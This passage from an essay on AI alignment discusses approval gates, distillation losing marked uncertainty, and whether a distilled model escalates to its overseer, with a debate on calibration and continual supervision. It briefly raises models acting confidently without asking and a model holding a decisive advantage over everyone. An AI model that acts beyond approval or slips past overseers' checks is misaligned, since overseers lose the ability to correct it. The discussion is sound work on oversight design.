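Provisional treatment answers the objection better than splitting does, because it can work without detecting novelty. A system that drafts payments but never sends them stays safe whether or not it detects that an invoice is odd, because its designers decided in advance which actions need approval, regardless of the model's confidence.

Deciding when to escalate becomes harder when the model has to judge for itself what is irreversible. Putting a pallet on a shelf is normally easy to undo, and the warehouse system would have to recognise the new product to see that this time it may not be. For routine actions, judging whether an action could do lasting harm is easier than judging whether an input is unfamiliar, but on unfamiliar inputs a model can get both wrong for the same reason. Plaut's learner, which has to choose between two untried actions with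 permanent results, can't tell which could do lasting harm without a mentor.

Distillation can also remove expressions of doubt. Suppose the amplified system guesses that a customer wants the cheapest option, and marks this as a guess. If the training target contains only the answer, the next model learns the guess without the mark. To prevent this, the target would have to include the doubt, and the student would have to reproduce it on questions it has not seen. Kang and colleagues' work on fine-tuning suggests this is possible for new questions of a known kind, but does not show it for new kinds of question.

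### Asking the overseer at run time

The remaining safeguard is to let the distilled model ask for help while it is in use. In one account of the scheme, training teaches the model to check with its overseer (the person and the assistants from earlier rounds) whenever it is uncertain what people would approve of. A reader asked whether the model was meant to do this at run time, and whether it was the main safety measure or a backup.

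Christiano replied that the overseer may be unavailable, so the model may have to act without asking. He wants a model that tries to do the right thing given its uncertainty. Showing that the outcome will be good requires a further argument about the model's competence and the difficulty of the situation, and access to the overseer can make that problem easier. Run-time escalation therefore helps his scheme, but he does not want its safety to depend on an overseer always being available.

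A model can only act sensibly on its uncertainty if it is uncertain, though, and in the confident errors described in earlier sections it is not. A critic in the prize discussion argued that whether to act or ask depends on how well calibrated the model's knowledge is, and that examples of when to ask are only a start towards that. A defender replied that the model learns to choose its next step from the whole situation, including how much of a hurry it is in, so it doesn't need retraining whenever circumstances change. The defender also granted that corrigibility would not guarantee that the model weighs the benefits and drawbacks of asking competently. The critic answered that training can't cover every situation, and that some, such as the model holding a decisive advantage over everyone else, will not arise during training.

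Another participant suggested continual supervision, in which a model that enters a sufficiently new domain requests fresh labels from its overseer. This would stop errors from accumulating, since each round would correct the model on the questions it now receives. But the model would request labels only if it detected that the domain was new. Random checks by the overseer, like those described earlier for cascades, would not require this, but they would catch few of the missed escalations, and only after the system had acted on the model's answers.
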